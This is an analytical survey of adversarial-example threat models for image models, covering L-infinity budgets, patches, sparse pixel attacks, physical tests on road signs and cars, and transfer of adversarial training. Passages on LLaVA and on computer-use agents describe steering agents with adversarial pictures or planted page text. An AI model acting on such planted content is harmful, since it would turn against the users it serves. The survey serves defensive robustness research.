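An L-infinity budget limits each coordinate separately, so an image with more coordinates allows more possible perturbations. Suppose we double an image's width and height by copying every pixel into a 2 × 2 block. The attacker can copy any perturbation of the small image in the same way without exceeding ε, and can now also change the four pixels in a block by different amounts. At 4/255, going from 224 × 224 to 448 × 448 doubles the largest possible L2 norm of a perturbation from 6.1 to 12.2.

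How much the attacker gains from higher resolution depends on the model. If a linear model averages each block of four pixels, every pixel gets a quarter of the old weight, so the total absolute weight and the largest possible change in the score stay the same. A model that also compares pixels within a block puts additional weight on their differences, which the attacker can exploit. But the same fine detail may also help the model recognise the object. This might be why Singh and colleagues found, to their surprise, that robust accuracy at a fixed ε rose when they increased the test resolution.

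RobustBench applies 4/255 to every ImageNet model, regardless of input size. Croce and colleagues treat resolution as a design choice, like architecture, and acknowledge that the attacker's search spaces are "not fully comparable" across resolutions.

ImageNet's smaller budget does not offset its higher resolution. The largest change allowed has an L2 size of 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 and 6.1 for an ImageNet image at 4/255. In the linear example with an average absolute weight of 0.01, the score can change by about 1 on CIFAR-10 and about 24 on ImageNet. Because ImageNet has 49 times as many coordinates, its budget would have to be about 0.16/255, far less than one colour step, to limit the score change to that of CIFAR-10.

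### Testing at a budget other than the trained one

Hou and Liu trained separate networks at 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and tested each at all five budgets. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack was 20-step PGD, so the figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

| Trained at | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
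| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

The ordinary network loses 49 points between 1/255 and 2/255, so testing at only one of these budgets would give a very different picture from testing only at the other. LLaVA, a vision-language model, had a similar threshold: attack success rose from 0% at 2/255 to 94% at 4/255. Tests well above such a threshold no longer distinguish between models. At 8/255, ordinary networks score zero or almost zero on all three of Hou and Liu's datasets, however much they differ at 1/255.

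Which defence performs better also depends on the attack budget. The network trained at 1/255 beats the one trained at 8/255 by 6.5 points under attacks at 1/255 and by one point at 2/255, but loses by 14.7 points at 4/255. A score at 8/255 alone does not show that the stronger training lowers accuracy on unaltered and weakly attacked images.

Training at the tested budget usually gave the best result. Hou and Liu tested two network sizes on three datasets, making 24 comparisons at nonzero budgets. The network trained at the tested budget did best in 18 of them. In the other six, the network trained at the next larger budget did best, by at most 1.6 points. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's budget therefore loses little by training slightly above it, though training far below it is much worse.

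Mądry and colleagues also found that their networks did as well or better at budgets below the trained one, but accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply just beyond the training budget of 0.3. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier found that a network becomes robust only at its training budget, but they trained with one-step attacks, which produce a much narrower range of examples than PGD.

Testing at several budgets can also expose a weak attack, since accuracy under a perfect attack cannot rise as ε grows. Kurakin and colleagues tested their adversarially trained ImageNet network at 2/255 and 8/255. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 74.5% under a one-step attack but fell from 29.1% to 3.0% under an iterative attack.

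Hou and Liu propose a single network for all budgets. A small added module takes the budget ε as an input and rescales the network's internal signals, and training uses randomly chosen budgets. When the module received the attacker's true budget, the ResNet-18 version had an accuracy of 93.9% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 45.2% under attack at 8/255. Both figures were higher than those of the network trained specifically for 8/255.

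A real defender rarely knows the attacker's budget. With the module set to zero, accuracy at 8/255 fell to 11.7%. With the module always set to 8/255, the network scored 87.4% on unaltered images and beat the ordinary 8/255 network at every tested budget, so the method is useful even when the budget is unknown. But on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the method's larger version scored 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that budget.

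### Choosing a pixel count or a patch area

Pixel counts and patch areas have no limit as standard as 4/255 is for full-image changes. Sometimes the setting determines the size. Kurakin and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition that could change only the pixels on glasses frames, though by a large amount. The attack on computer-use agents had to fit inside a picture on the screen, and the patch for robots was a 25 cm square. Patch-Fool replaced a single transformer token, so the model determined the size of the patch.

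Other researchers try a range of sizes or let the attack find the smallest one that works. Bailey and colleagues tested fixed patches from 40 to 100 pixels wide on LLaVA and found the size at which they started to succeed. CornerSearch and the homotopy attack add pixels or coordinates until the label changes, so no one has to choose an arbitrary limit in advance. The size they find still depends on how good the search is.

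Resolution affects these limits differently from how it affects ε. Fifty pixels make up 4.9% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.1% of a 224 × 224 image. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 5% of the area allows 51 changed pixels, so it differs from a 50-pixel limit mainly in whether those pixels must be next to each other. At 224 × 224, it allows 2,508, about 50 times as many as the 50-pixel limit.

### Why no exchange rate links the three limits

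The number of pixels, or the size of patch, that equals a full-image budget of 4/255 depends on how the change is measured. The table gives the largest possible changes for a 224 × 224 colour image, with uncapped pixels and an uncapped patch.

| Limit | Pixels changed | Largest single change | Largest L1 | Largest L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 on the full image | 50,176 | 0.016 | 2,361 | 6.1 |
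| 50 pixels anywhere | 50 | 1 | 150 | 12.2 |
| 50 × 50 patch, 5% of the area | 2,500 | 1 | 7,500 | 86.6 |

The full-image change affects the most pixels but has the smallest L2 norm. The 50-pixel change has twice the L2 norm of the full-image change but a sixteenth of its L1 norm.

Published conversions between norms hold in only one direction. Shafahi and colleagues describe a guarantee with an L2 radius of 3 on ImageNet as roughly equivalent to an L-infinity budget of 2/255. The arithmetic is right for a change that moves every coordinate by 2/255, which has an L2 size of about 3.04. But the L2 guarantee also covers an attacker who turns three black pixels white, which an L-infinity guarantee at 2/255 does not cover because each pixel changes by more than 2/255.

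There is no fixed conversion between an L1 budget and an L-infinity cap. When Shirian and colleagues held the L1 budget constant, the smallest L-infinity cap that preserved at least 95% of an attack's success ranged from 2/255 to 32/255, depending on the model and the attack.

A researcher could instead treat two limits as equal if they give the same attack success on a particular model, though limits that match for one goal may not match for another. On LLaVA, a budget of 4/255 and a fixed 60 × 60 patch did about equally well at the simpler goal, but the patch almost always failed at the harder one.

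## The dispute over realism

Because no formula converts a full-image budget into a patch size, a researcher who wants to test against plausible attacks has to ask what attackers can actually do. A common argument for patches runs as follows:

1. Someone who attacks a camera from outside controls only part of what it sees.
2. The change doesn't have to be invisible, only unsuspicious.
3. An uncapped patch therefore describes such an attacker better than faint noise across the whole image.

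This works fairly well for a sticker on a road sign, but much less well for attackers who edit digital files. Even on road signs, patches have been far less effective in realistic tests than in simple digital ones.

### Control over part of the scene

An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign cannot change the sky behind it, so most full-image perturbations are not possible for them. However, the area an attacker controls can be large. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a pattern that covered a whole car.

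Attackers can also change a scene without a pattern. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that knocking over a stop sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and stops every classifier from reading the sign. Covering the sign with a bag has the same effect. The bag technically counts as a large uncapped patch, but it also hides the sign from people, so a better classifier would not help. Self-driving cars need another way to cope with missing signs, which may also limit the harm a sticker can do.

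The premise fails altogether for someone who uploads a photo, since that person can change every coordinate of the file.

### Unsuspicious rather than invisible

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they may use:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways people cannot detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the changes may be obvious, as long as the image still shows the same thing.
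- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may supply anything that looks genuine to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may supply anything that carries a certain payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may supply anything at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes. Yet more than fifty papers on defences had used small-norm limits, which fit that kind of attack best. People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with cropped edges, so the uploader's changes can be visible. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can spray or cover the number plate, which also stops a person from reading it in the photograph.

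*Rogue Signs* (2018) describes an attack that alters harmless signs, such as advertisements and logos, so that a recognition system classifies them as traffic signs. A passer-by could see the altered logo clearly without finding it suspicious.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety still helps, since a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone finds it. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, expect a patch ten inches square on a road sign to draw attention. The uncapped patch family includes garish patterns that a guard would notice at once, so it gives the attacker more freedom than the second premise allows. How much this extra freedom matters depends on who is watching, and a thief who unlocks a stolen phone at home has no observers to avoid.

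### Small norms as a minimum test

Researchers who defend small-norm tests mostly accept that the tests don't represent a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited", but argue that a classifier that fails against small-norm changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. Croce and colleagues likewise describe this kind of robustness as necessary but not sufficient. Such tests are also easy to score, because an image very close to a labelled one should keep its label. According to Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues, this test was meant as a toy problem when a 2014 paper introduced it, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other settings.

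An attacker who can make any content-preserving change to a whole file can also change each coordinate by 4/255, so resisting such changes is a minimum test for a model facing that attacker. This reasoning does not apply to a vandal with stickers, who cannot produce full-image noise. A model could fail at 4/255 and still resist every sticker of a given size. The claim that a model that fails at 4/255 will "almost certainly" fail against stickers is therefore a prediction about how fragile networks behave, and it needs evidence from actual patches.

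Robustness within an L-infinity budget guarantees little against other kinds of changes to an image. Gilmer and colleagues took Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which at the time nobody had broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3, and changed only the background around each digit, by any amount. The network's accuracy fell to zero, though the digits stayed readable. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, with a median of six queries and no access to the weights.

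Gilmer and colleagues add that a defence can make an even simpler attack easier. An attacker can submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, and adversarial training often raises the error rate on unaltered images. In Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 tests, training at 8/255 cost 11.0 points of accuracy on unaltered images and gained 43.1 points under attack. Suppose attacks at 8/255 make up a share p of all inputs and every error costs the same. The trained network then gives more correct answers only if:

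43.1 × p > 11.0 × (1 − p)

This requires p to exceed about 20%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for another defence, with a break-even point of 7.1%. In practice, errors are rarely equally harmful, and one successful attack may do more harm than hundreds of ordinary mistakes, so a defence can be worthwhile even when p is well below these values.

### Printed patches under realistic lighting

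In 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used stickers and posters to make object detectors miss real stop signs. Their method, RP2, became a standard attack on road signs. Gilmer and colleagues describe an earlier version of these signs as "far from subtle". Hingun and colleagues estimate that the stickers covered about as much area as two 10 × 20 inch rectangles. That is 37% of the surface of a 36-inch-wide stop sign.

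Physical tests take so much work that most use only a few signs. The REAP benchmark places digital patches on 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. Hingun and colleagues worked out the viewing angle and lighting for each sign, then adjusted the patch to match. They assumed white-box access and made one patch for each type of sign, using five photographs that they left out of the test. The table gives the share of signs that each of three detectors missed or mislabelled.

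| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

The smallest patch added 11 to 18 percentage points to the error. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less effective than researchers had believed, and contrast this with success rates above 90% for imperceptible L-infinity perturbations. Their conclusion seems right for small patches but is harder to accept for the largest, which made the detectors fail on half to nearly three quarters of the signs and is closest in size to what Eykholt and colleagues used.

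Simple digital tests exaggerated the danger from patches. In a version of the benchmark with 11 broad types of sign, Hingun and colleagues compared real photographs with a single artificial image of each sign pasted onto various backgrounds. Among signs the detector had found without a patch, the smallest patch fooled Faster R-CNN on 73.1% of artificial signs and 39.2% of real ones, and YOLOF on 88.6% and 38.9%. The gap varied so much between types of sign that no fixed correction would turn one result into the other.

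Lighting mattered more than viewing angle. REAP models it with a simple formula, in which a patch colour P appears in the photograph as:

P′ = αP + β

Here α sets the contrast and β the brightness. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, black appears as 0.2 and white as 0.7, so the patch can't use the full range from 0 to 1. The uncapped patch family therefore includes pixel values that a printed sticker can't show under such lighting. Without the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

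Hingun and colleagues also trained the detectors on patched signs. With the two large patches, this cut Faster R-CNN's error from 50.0% to 13.9%, but YOLOF's only from 72.8% to 57.7%. Using one patch per type of sign is a fairly weak attack. When they made a separate small patch for every sign, success against the Faster R-CNN trained on patched signs rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. They argue that the weaker attack is more worrying in practice, because a single sticker design could work on a very large number of signs.

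### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system without access to the system's model. Wang, Xie and colleagues later tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They rebuilt three published sticker attacks, including RP2, and optimised each one against two public detectors. They then drove four recent car models towards the altered signs at 5 miles per hour. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, and they tested each three times.

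Two combinations hid the sign every time, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between models. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. Transfer between research models was a poor guide to which attack would fool a car. One success used RP2, which had the lowest reported transfer rate (18.9%), while the attack with the highest (89.8%) never worked.

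Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. A hiding attack against such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are n such moments, and the sticker works with probability p at each one independently, then:

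chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and remembers any detection, a sticker that works 90% of the time hides the sign on only 35% of approaches, while a fake sign that the car detects 10% of the time succeeds on 65%. Successive camera frames look alike, so the chances are not fully independent and the effect is probably smaller. Still, when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access.

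Memory cannot explain all the attacks' failures on the road. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the research detectors and the cars' own models may matter more.

The test was also small. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but the estimate counts every car from five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

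A car can also misread a sign or miss an object without driving any differently. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector fail more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans a route.

### Field tests in 2026

Some recent attacks have controlled a whole vehicle. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers programmed a test vehicle to drive straight and showed it patches on a phone screen. By switching between patches for left, straight and right, they steered it through the full planned sequence in both test environments. They had optimised the patches under varying brightness, contrast, size and blur. This shows that a camera and changing light don't rule out precise control, though a test platform is very different from a commercial car.

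*Off the Rails* (2026) shows why success in one scene can mislead. On a single recorded drive, an optimised patch succeeded against all four driving planners tested, but across all the recorded drives, one planner's score fell by at most 3.3%. Digital attacks badly degraded the same planner, so it was not robust in general.

Attackers may not need optimisation. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns against stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views. The patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther from one commercial camera, or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving system.

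The patterned car in TechSpot's report was a 2009 Toyota Yaris. In August 2026, during the Def Con conference in Las Vegas, the security professional Bill Swearingen had it driven past a Flock surveillance camera, which reads number plates. Swearingen told TechCrunch that "we proved it was effective", but this is the developer's own verdict. The pattern came from a program that had run about 31 million tests against detection software and, according to Swearingen, could defeat all 11 open-source detectors it was tried on. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports that opponents of the cameras are trying physical barriers, a cruder method, as well as AI-generated patterns, much as Gilmer and colleagues had expected for number plates.

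### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers outside research mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial examples little priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that came from an adversarial example or a gradient calculation.

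Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages, which then needed human review. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

Real systems also give attackers less access and information than a research model does. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. The attacker may get no immediate answer and may not know that a model was involved.

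The number of queries is also a poor measure of the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The team in third place used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

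This is good evidence that phishers and spammers have easier options than computing gradients, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The sample contained only web pages the detector was uncertain about, so an attack that made it confidently wrong would not have appeared. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for software that detects network intrusions, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new search for evidence.

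Publicised cases need the same care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that people had described as real-world examples. In some, academics attacked working systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack them.

An attacker with no skill in machine learning can also print a published universal patch, which relies on gradients someone else computed. Swearingen's program, as TechSpot describes it, tries a pattern, checks whether the software still recognises the object, and adjusts the pattern. This takes a great many queries but no gradients. A defence that only hides or distorts the model's gradients would not stop either attack.

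### When a capped patch is realistic

Hingun and colleagues suggest that future work could study large patches with an L-infinity cap, because their largest uncapped patches were so conspicuous. On a road sign, such a patch would be a poster that looks almost exactly like the original sign.

Such small differences are hard to preserve through a camera. Under REAP's lighting formula, the difference between two printed colours is multiplied by α, while the brightness term β cancels out. With α = 0.5, a difference of 4/255 in print becomes 2/255 in the photograph, even before printing errors, blur and camera noise. A cap on the printed colours therefore differs from a cap on the pixels the model receives.

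In a talk on fooling image classifiers, Hammel described an altered picture of a stop sign. A model classified the image file as a speed limit sign, but classified a smartphone photo of it correctly. Hammel concluded that such attacks need an input that is exact to the last bit. That is too strong as a general rule, because Kurakin and colleagues had found in 2016 that many full-image perturbations still worked after being printed and photographed. An attacker can also include blur, resizing and compression in the optimisation, but making the perturbation robust to each of these uses part of the budget, which is already small at 4/255.

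A capped patch makes most sense when all of the following hold:

- The attacker controls one region of a digital image and nothing around it.
- People will look at that region, so it has to seem ordinary.
- The pixel values reach the model nearly unchanged, or after processing that the attacker can predict.

An image posted on a web page that a software agent will view can meet all three conditions. The attacks on computer-use agents described earlier used such images, with a cap of 25/255.

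An L-infinity cap is stricter than an attacker's real constraints if the attacker chooses the picture. Someone who posts a holiday photo can pick any photo, and nobody will compare it with an unaltered original. The photo only has to look normal, which makes it a non-suspicious input in Gilmer and colleagues' terms. A cap of 4/255 or 25/255 around one photo covers only some of the attacker's options, so a model that resists those changes may still fail on a different picture. The cap is more realistic when the attacker has to keep a particular image, such as a company logo or a product photo that customers know.

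### Four settings compared

| Setting | Closest perturbation family | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Road sign | uncapped patch, limited by physical size and lighting | a similar model, and luck with transfer |
| Face recognition at a door | uncapped patch on glasses or another accessory | the weights, or a similar model |
| Uploaded photo | full-image, often with a large budget or none | a few queries, or a similar model |
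| Picture within a screenshot | capped patch | usually the weights of the model the agent uses |

A patch on a road sign moves and grows in the image as the car approaches, so its size should be stated in inches. The carmaker keeps its model secret, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that stickers designed on public detectors will usually fail. Removing the sign would work better for an attacker who only wants the car to miss it.

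How realistic a patch attack on face recognition is depends on whether anyone is watching. Glasses with a printed pattern are a patch with no cap on how much each pixel can change, and they may not look odd to a guard. But if the attacker has to pass as a particular person, the guard may compare faces too. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the attacker would then prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which can fool both the guard and the software. With no guard, the attacker could even wear a mask, so a patch limited to the glasses leaves out most of the attacker's options.

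Someone who uploads a photo controls every pixel, so a patch limit would be artificial. A person trying to get a banned picture past a filter only has to keep its content recognisable. They can crop it, add a border or heavily alter the background, and many of these changes exceed any small L-infinity budget. Full-image robustness at 4/255 is therefore a minimum test for such a filter. However, assuming white-box access often overstates what the attacker has, since the site may block an account after its first banned upload.

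In a screenshot, the attacker's picture sits among menus, text and other people's posts. Small changes to the picture are practical because the software captures it without a camera. The attacker's main problem is access to the model, because patches made for one set of vision-language models failed on models outside that set. An agent built on openly released weights is therefore much more exposed than one whose model is secret. It may also be easier for the attacker to write instructions to the agent as ordinary text on the page. A faint patch is worth the extra work mainly when people or filters would notice the text.

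## Does adversarial training transfer between perturbation families?

Adversarial training usually covers only one perturbation family, full-image changes within an L-infinity budget. A defender who uses the resulting model against stickers or scattered pixels is relying on transfer of robustness, meaning that a defence built for one family also works against another. L-infinity training transfers fairly well to L2 and L1 changes, but poorly to attacks that change a few pixels with no limit on the size of each change. It sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to patches.

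### Guaranteed and observed transfer

Some transfer is guaranteed when one perturbation set contains another. Even without an L-infinity cap, changing a pixel moves its three coordinates by at most 1 each, so a change to k pixels has an L1 size of at most 3k and an L2 size of at most √(3k). Together with the earlier containment results, these bounds give the following guarantees.

| A model that resists every... | also resists every... |
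|---|---|
| full-image change of at most ε | capped patch or capped sparse change with the same ε |
| uncapped change to k pixels | uncapped patch, or set of patches, of at most k pixels in total |
| change with an L1 size of up to B | uncapped change to at most B/3 pixels |
| change with an L2 size of up to r | uncapped change to at most r²/3 pixels |

For example, a model that resists every L1 change of up to 12, a common budget on CIFAR-10, also resists every change to four pixels. On ImageNet, an L1 budget of 75 covers every change to 25 pixels.

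A model that resists every perturbation in one set also resists every perturbation in any smaller set it contains, but adversarial training alone does not prove that a model resists the whole larger set. When neither set contains the other, as with full-image noise and uncapped patches, only testing can show whether robustness transfers.

### From L-infinity to L2 and L1

Singh and colleagues tested ImageNet models trained against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255, some their own and some from other teams. They did no training against L2 or L1 attacks. They ran AutoAttack on 5,000 images with three separate limits: 4/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 75 in L1. The table gives accuracy for some of the models. A "stem" is the first part of the network, which turns pixels into the units that later layers process.

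| Model | Unaltered | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, earlier study | 67.4% | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S, same earlier study | 66.6% | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ViT-S | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 72.6% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
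| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 75.2% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |

Robustness clearly transfers in the better models. With an L1 budget of 20, Shirian and colleagues fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 89% of the images it had classified correctly, and the budget here is almost four times as large. The three columns have no common scale, though, so ViT-S's scores of 50.4% in L2 and 48.1% in L-infinity do not mean that it is more robust to L2 changes.

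Part of this transfer comes from overlap between the perturbation sets. An L2 attacker with a radius of 2 can use the whole budget to move four coordinates across their full range. It can also spread the budget evenly over at least 16,257 coordinates (about 11% of the image), so that none moves by more than 4/255. The L1 attacker can move 75 coordinates across their full range, or spread its budget evenly over at least 4,782 coordinates to keep each change within 4/255. L-infinity training covers only the spread-out changes.

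A model's L-infinity score is a poor guide to how much of its robustness transfers to other norms. The ResNet-50 and ViT-S from the earlier study differ by one point in L-infinity at 4/255, but by 23 points in L2 and 18 in L1. ConvNeXt-B had the highest L-infinity score in the 2023 comparison, yet ViT-B scored 6.9 points higher in L2 and 8.5 points higher in L1.

Much of the difference came from the stem, which normally cuts the image into separate squares, 16 × 16 in ViT-S and 4 × 4 in ConvNeXt-T. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a few small convolutions that shrink the image gradually. On ConvNeXt-T, this raised the L-infinity score by less than a point but the L2 and L1 scores by about ten points each. They call the reason an open question.

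Some changes to the training recipe moved the scores in opposite directions. Adding heavy data augmentation (strong random edits to the training images) to ConvNeXt-T with its usual stem raised L-infinity accuracy at 4/255 from 41.6% to 46.5%, but lowered L2 accuracy from 42.4% to 38.1% and L1 accuracy from 18.9% to 14.9%. Anyone who tuned this model on L-infinity accuracy alone would not have noticed that it had become weaker against L2 and L1 attacks.

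### From L-infinity to a few pixels

Transfer is much weaker when the attacker can change a few pixels to any colour. Zhong and Liu ran their Sparse-AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 models trained in different ways. Each range in the table covers two to four models. In the sparse-trained rows, there is a separate model for each pixel limit.

| Trained against | Unaltered | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
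|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (one model) | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 85–92% | 23–25% | 11–13% | 5–7% |
| L2, 0.5 | 90–95% | 31–44% | 14–26% | 5–14% |
| L1, 12 | 76–81% | 43–46% | 28–29% | 17% |
| sparse changes found by PGD₀ | 78–91% | 14–15% | 6–7% | 2–5% |
| sparse changes found by Sparse-PGD | 81–90% | 57–72% | 38–64% | 36–62% |

When an attacker changes ten pixels, or 1% of the image, L-infinity-trained models still classify almost 25% of the images correctly. At twenty pixels, they classify about 6% correctly. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, L-infinity-trained models kept only 6% to 12% accuracy at ten pixels.

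L1 training transfers best, which is consistent with the sizes of the perturbation sets. A change to ten uncapped pixels can have an L1 size of up to 30, and a change to twenty can reach 60. Both limits exceed the trained budget of 12, but an L1 attack at least produces some large, concentrated changes, which an L-infinity attack at 8/255 never does. Zhong and Liu similarly note that L1 attacks produce relatively sparse changes.

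Measured transfer also depends on the attack. Under SparseFool, an older gradient attack, one of the L-infinity-trained models kept 52.6% accuracy at 20 pixels, 35 points more than the ordinary model's 17.5%. The same trained model kept 25.2% under PGD₀, 6.1% under Sparse-RS and 5.3% under the full ensemble, which reduced the ordinary model to zero. Most of the apparent robustness came from SparseFool's failure to find perturbations that would have fooled the trained model.

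A weak attack causes similar problems when it is used for training. One model trained on PGD₀'s sparse changes kept 56.0% accuracy when PGD₀ attacked it with 20 pixels, but only 2.4% under the ensemble. All the L-infinity-trained models did better under the ensemble, although their training included no sparse changes. Training on sparse changes found by a weak attack can therefore protect less against sparse attacks than training on L-infinity changes found by a strong one.

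### Does training help most against sparse attacks?

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (February 2026) seem to contradict these results in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. They conclude that adversarial training is "particularly effective at improving robustness against sparse adversarial attacks". They tested nine architectures on four image datasets and found that, after adversarial training, attacks with norms close to L1 changed a much larger share of the pixels, and almost the whole image on many of the trained models.

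Duhme and colleagues trained differently, drawing p at random between 1 and 2 for each attacked training image and limiting the attack in the corresponding Lp norm. Their models were therefore trained on L1-like changes, so the results don't measure transfer from L-infinity training. This kind of training also helps in Zhong and Liu's table, where the L1-trained models have 43% to 46% accuracy at ten pixels and the ordinary model has 0.5%.

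The attacks also had no pixel limit. Duhme and colleagues set ε separately for each model so that the attack cut the model's accuracy to a third of its normal value, and then measured how many pixels had changed. A more robust model therefore gets a larger ε. Because no coordinate can move by more than 1, using up a larger L1 budget takes more coordinates, so some of the extra spread may come from the budget itself.

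An attack that changes most of the image does not prove that changing a few pixels would have failed. The number of pixels changed also depends heavily on the attack algorithm. In Duhme and colleagues' own comparison, an L1-limited attack changed more pixels on most models than a different attack with a nearly identical limit, p = 1.01. They write that adversarial training forces successful perturbations to alter more of the input, but on the L1-trained models in Zhong and Liu's tests, changing 2% of the pixels was enough to cause errors on almost four in five of the images the models had classified correctly.

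Training with norms between L1 and L2 probably helps against sparse changes, but the evidence does not support the claim that it helps more against them than against other perturbation families. Testing that claim would require attacking the same models with a strong sparse attack at fixed pixel limits, then comparing the gain with the gain against other families.

### What patches reveal about sparse-trained models

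Zhong and Liu's own sparse-trained models look far stronger. They trained these models by running 20 steps of Sparse-PGD on each batch and letting it change six times as many pixels as in the test. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a model's outputs on the original and attacked images, accuracy against 20-pixel attacks reached 61.7%. It was only 34.0% when training used the test's pixel limit. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, a sparse-trained model kept 61.2% accuracy when the attacker could change 200 pixels, while an ordinary model's accuracy fell to zero.

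The same paper then attacks these models with uncapped patches.

| Attack | Pixels | Ordinary | Sparse-trained | Patch-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two 3 × 3 patches | 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 patch | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet subset, two 10 × 10 patches | 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet subset, one 14 × 14 patch | 196 | 1.7% | 14.6% | 39.6% |

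Two 10 × 10 patches change at most 200 pixels, so a model's true accuracy against 200 arbitrary pixels cannot be higher than its accuracy against these patches. The sparse-trained ImageNet model's true accuracy against 200 pixels is therefore at most about 10%, not the measured 61.2%. Both tests used 500 images, too many for chance to explain the 51-point gap. On CIFAR-10, the two small patches lower the upper bound on accuracy against 20 pixels from 61.7% to 46.7%, assuming both results come from the same model, as their identical accuracy on unaltered images suggests.

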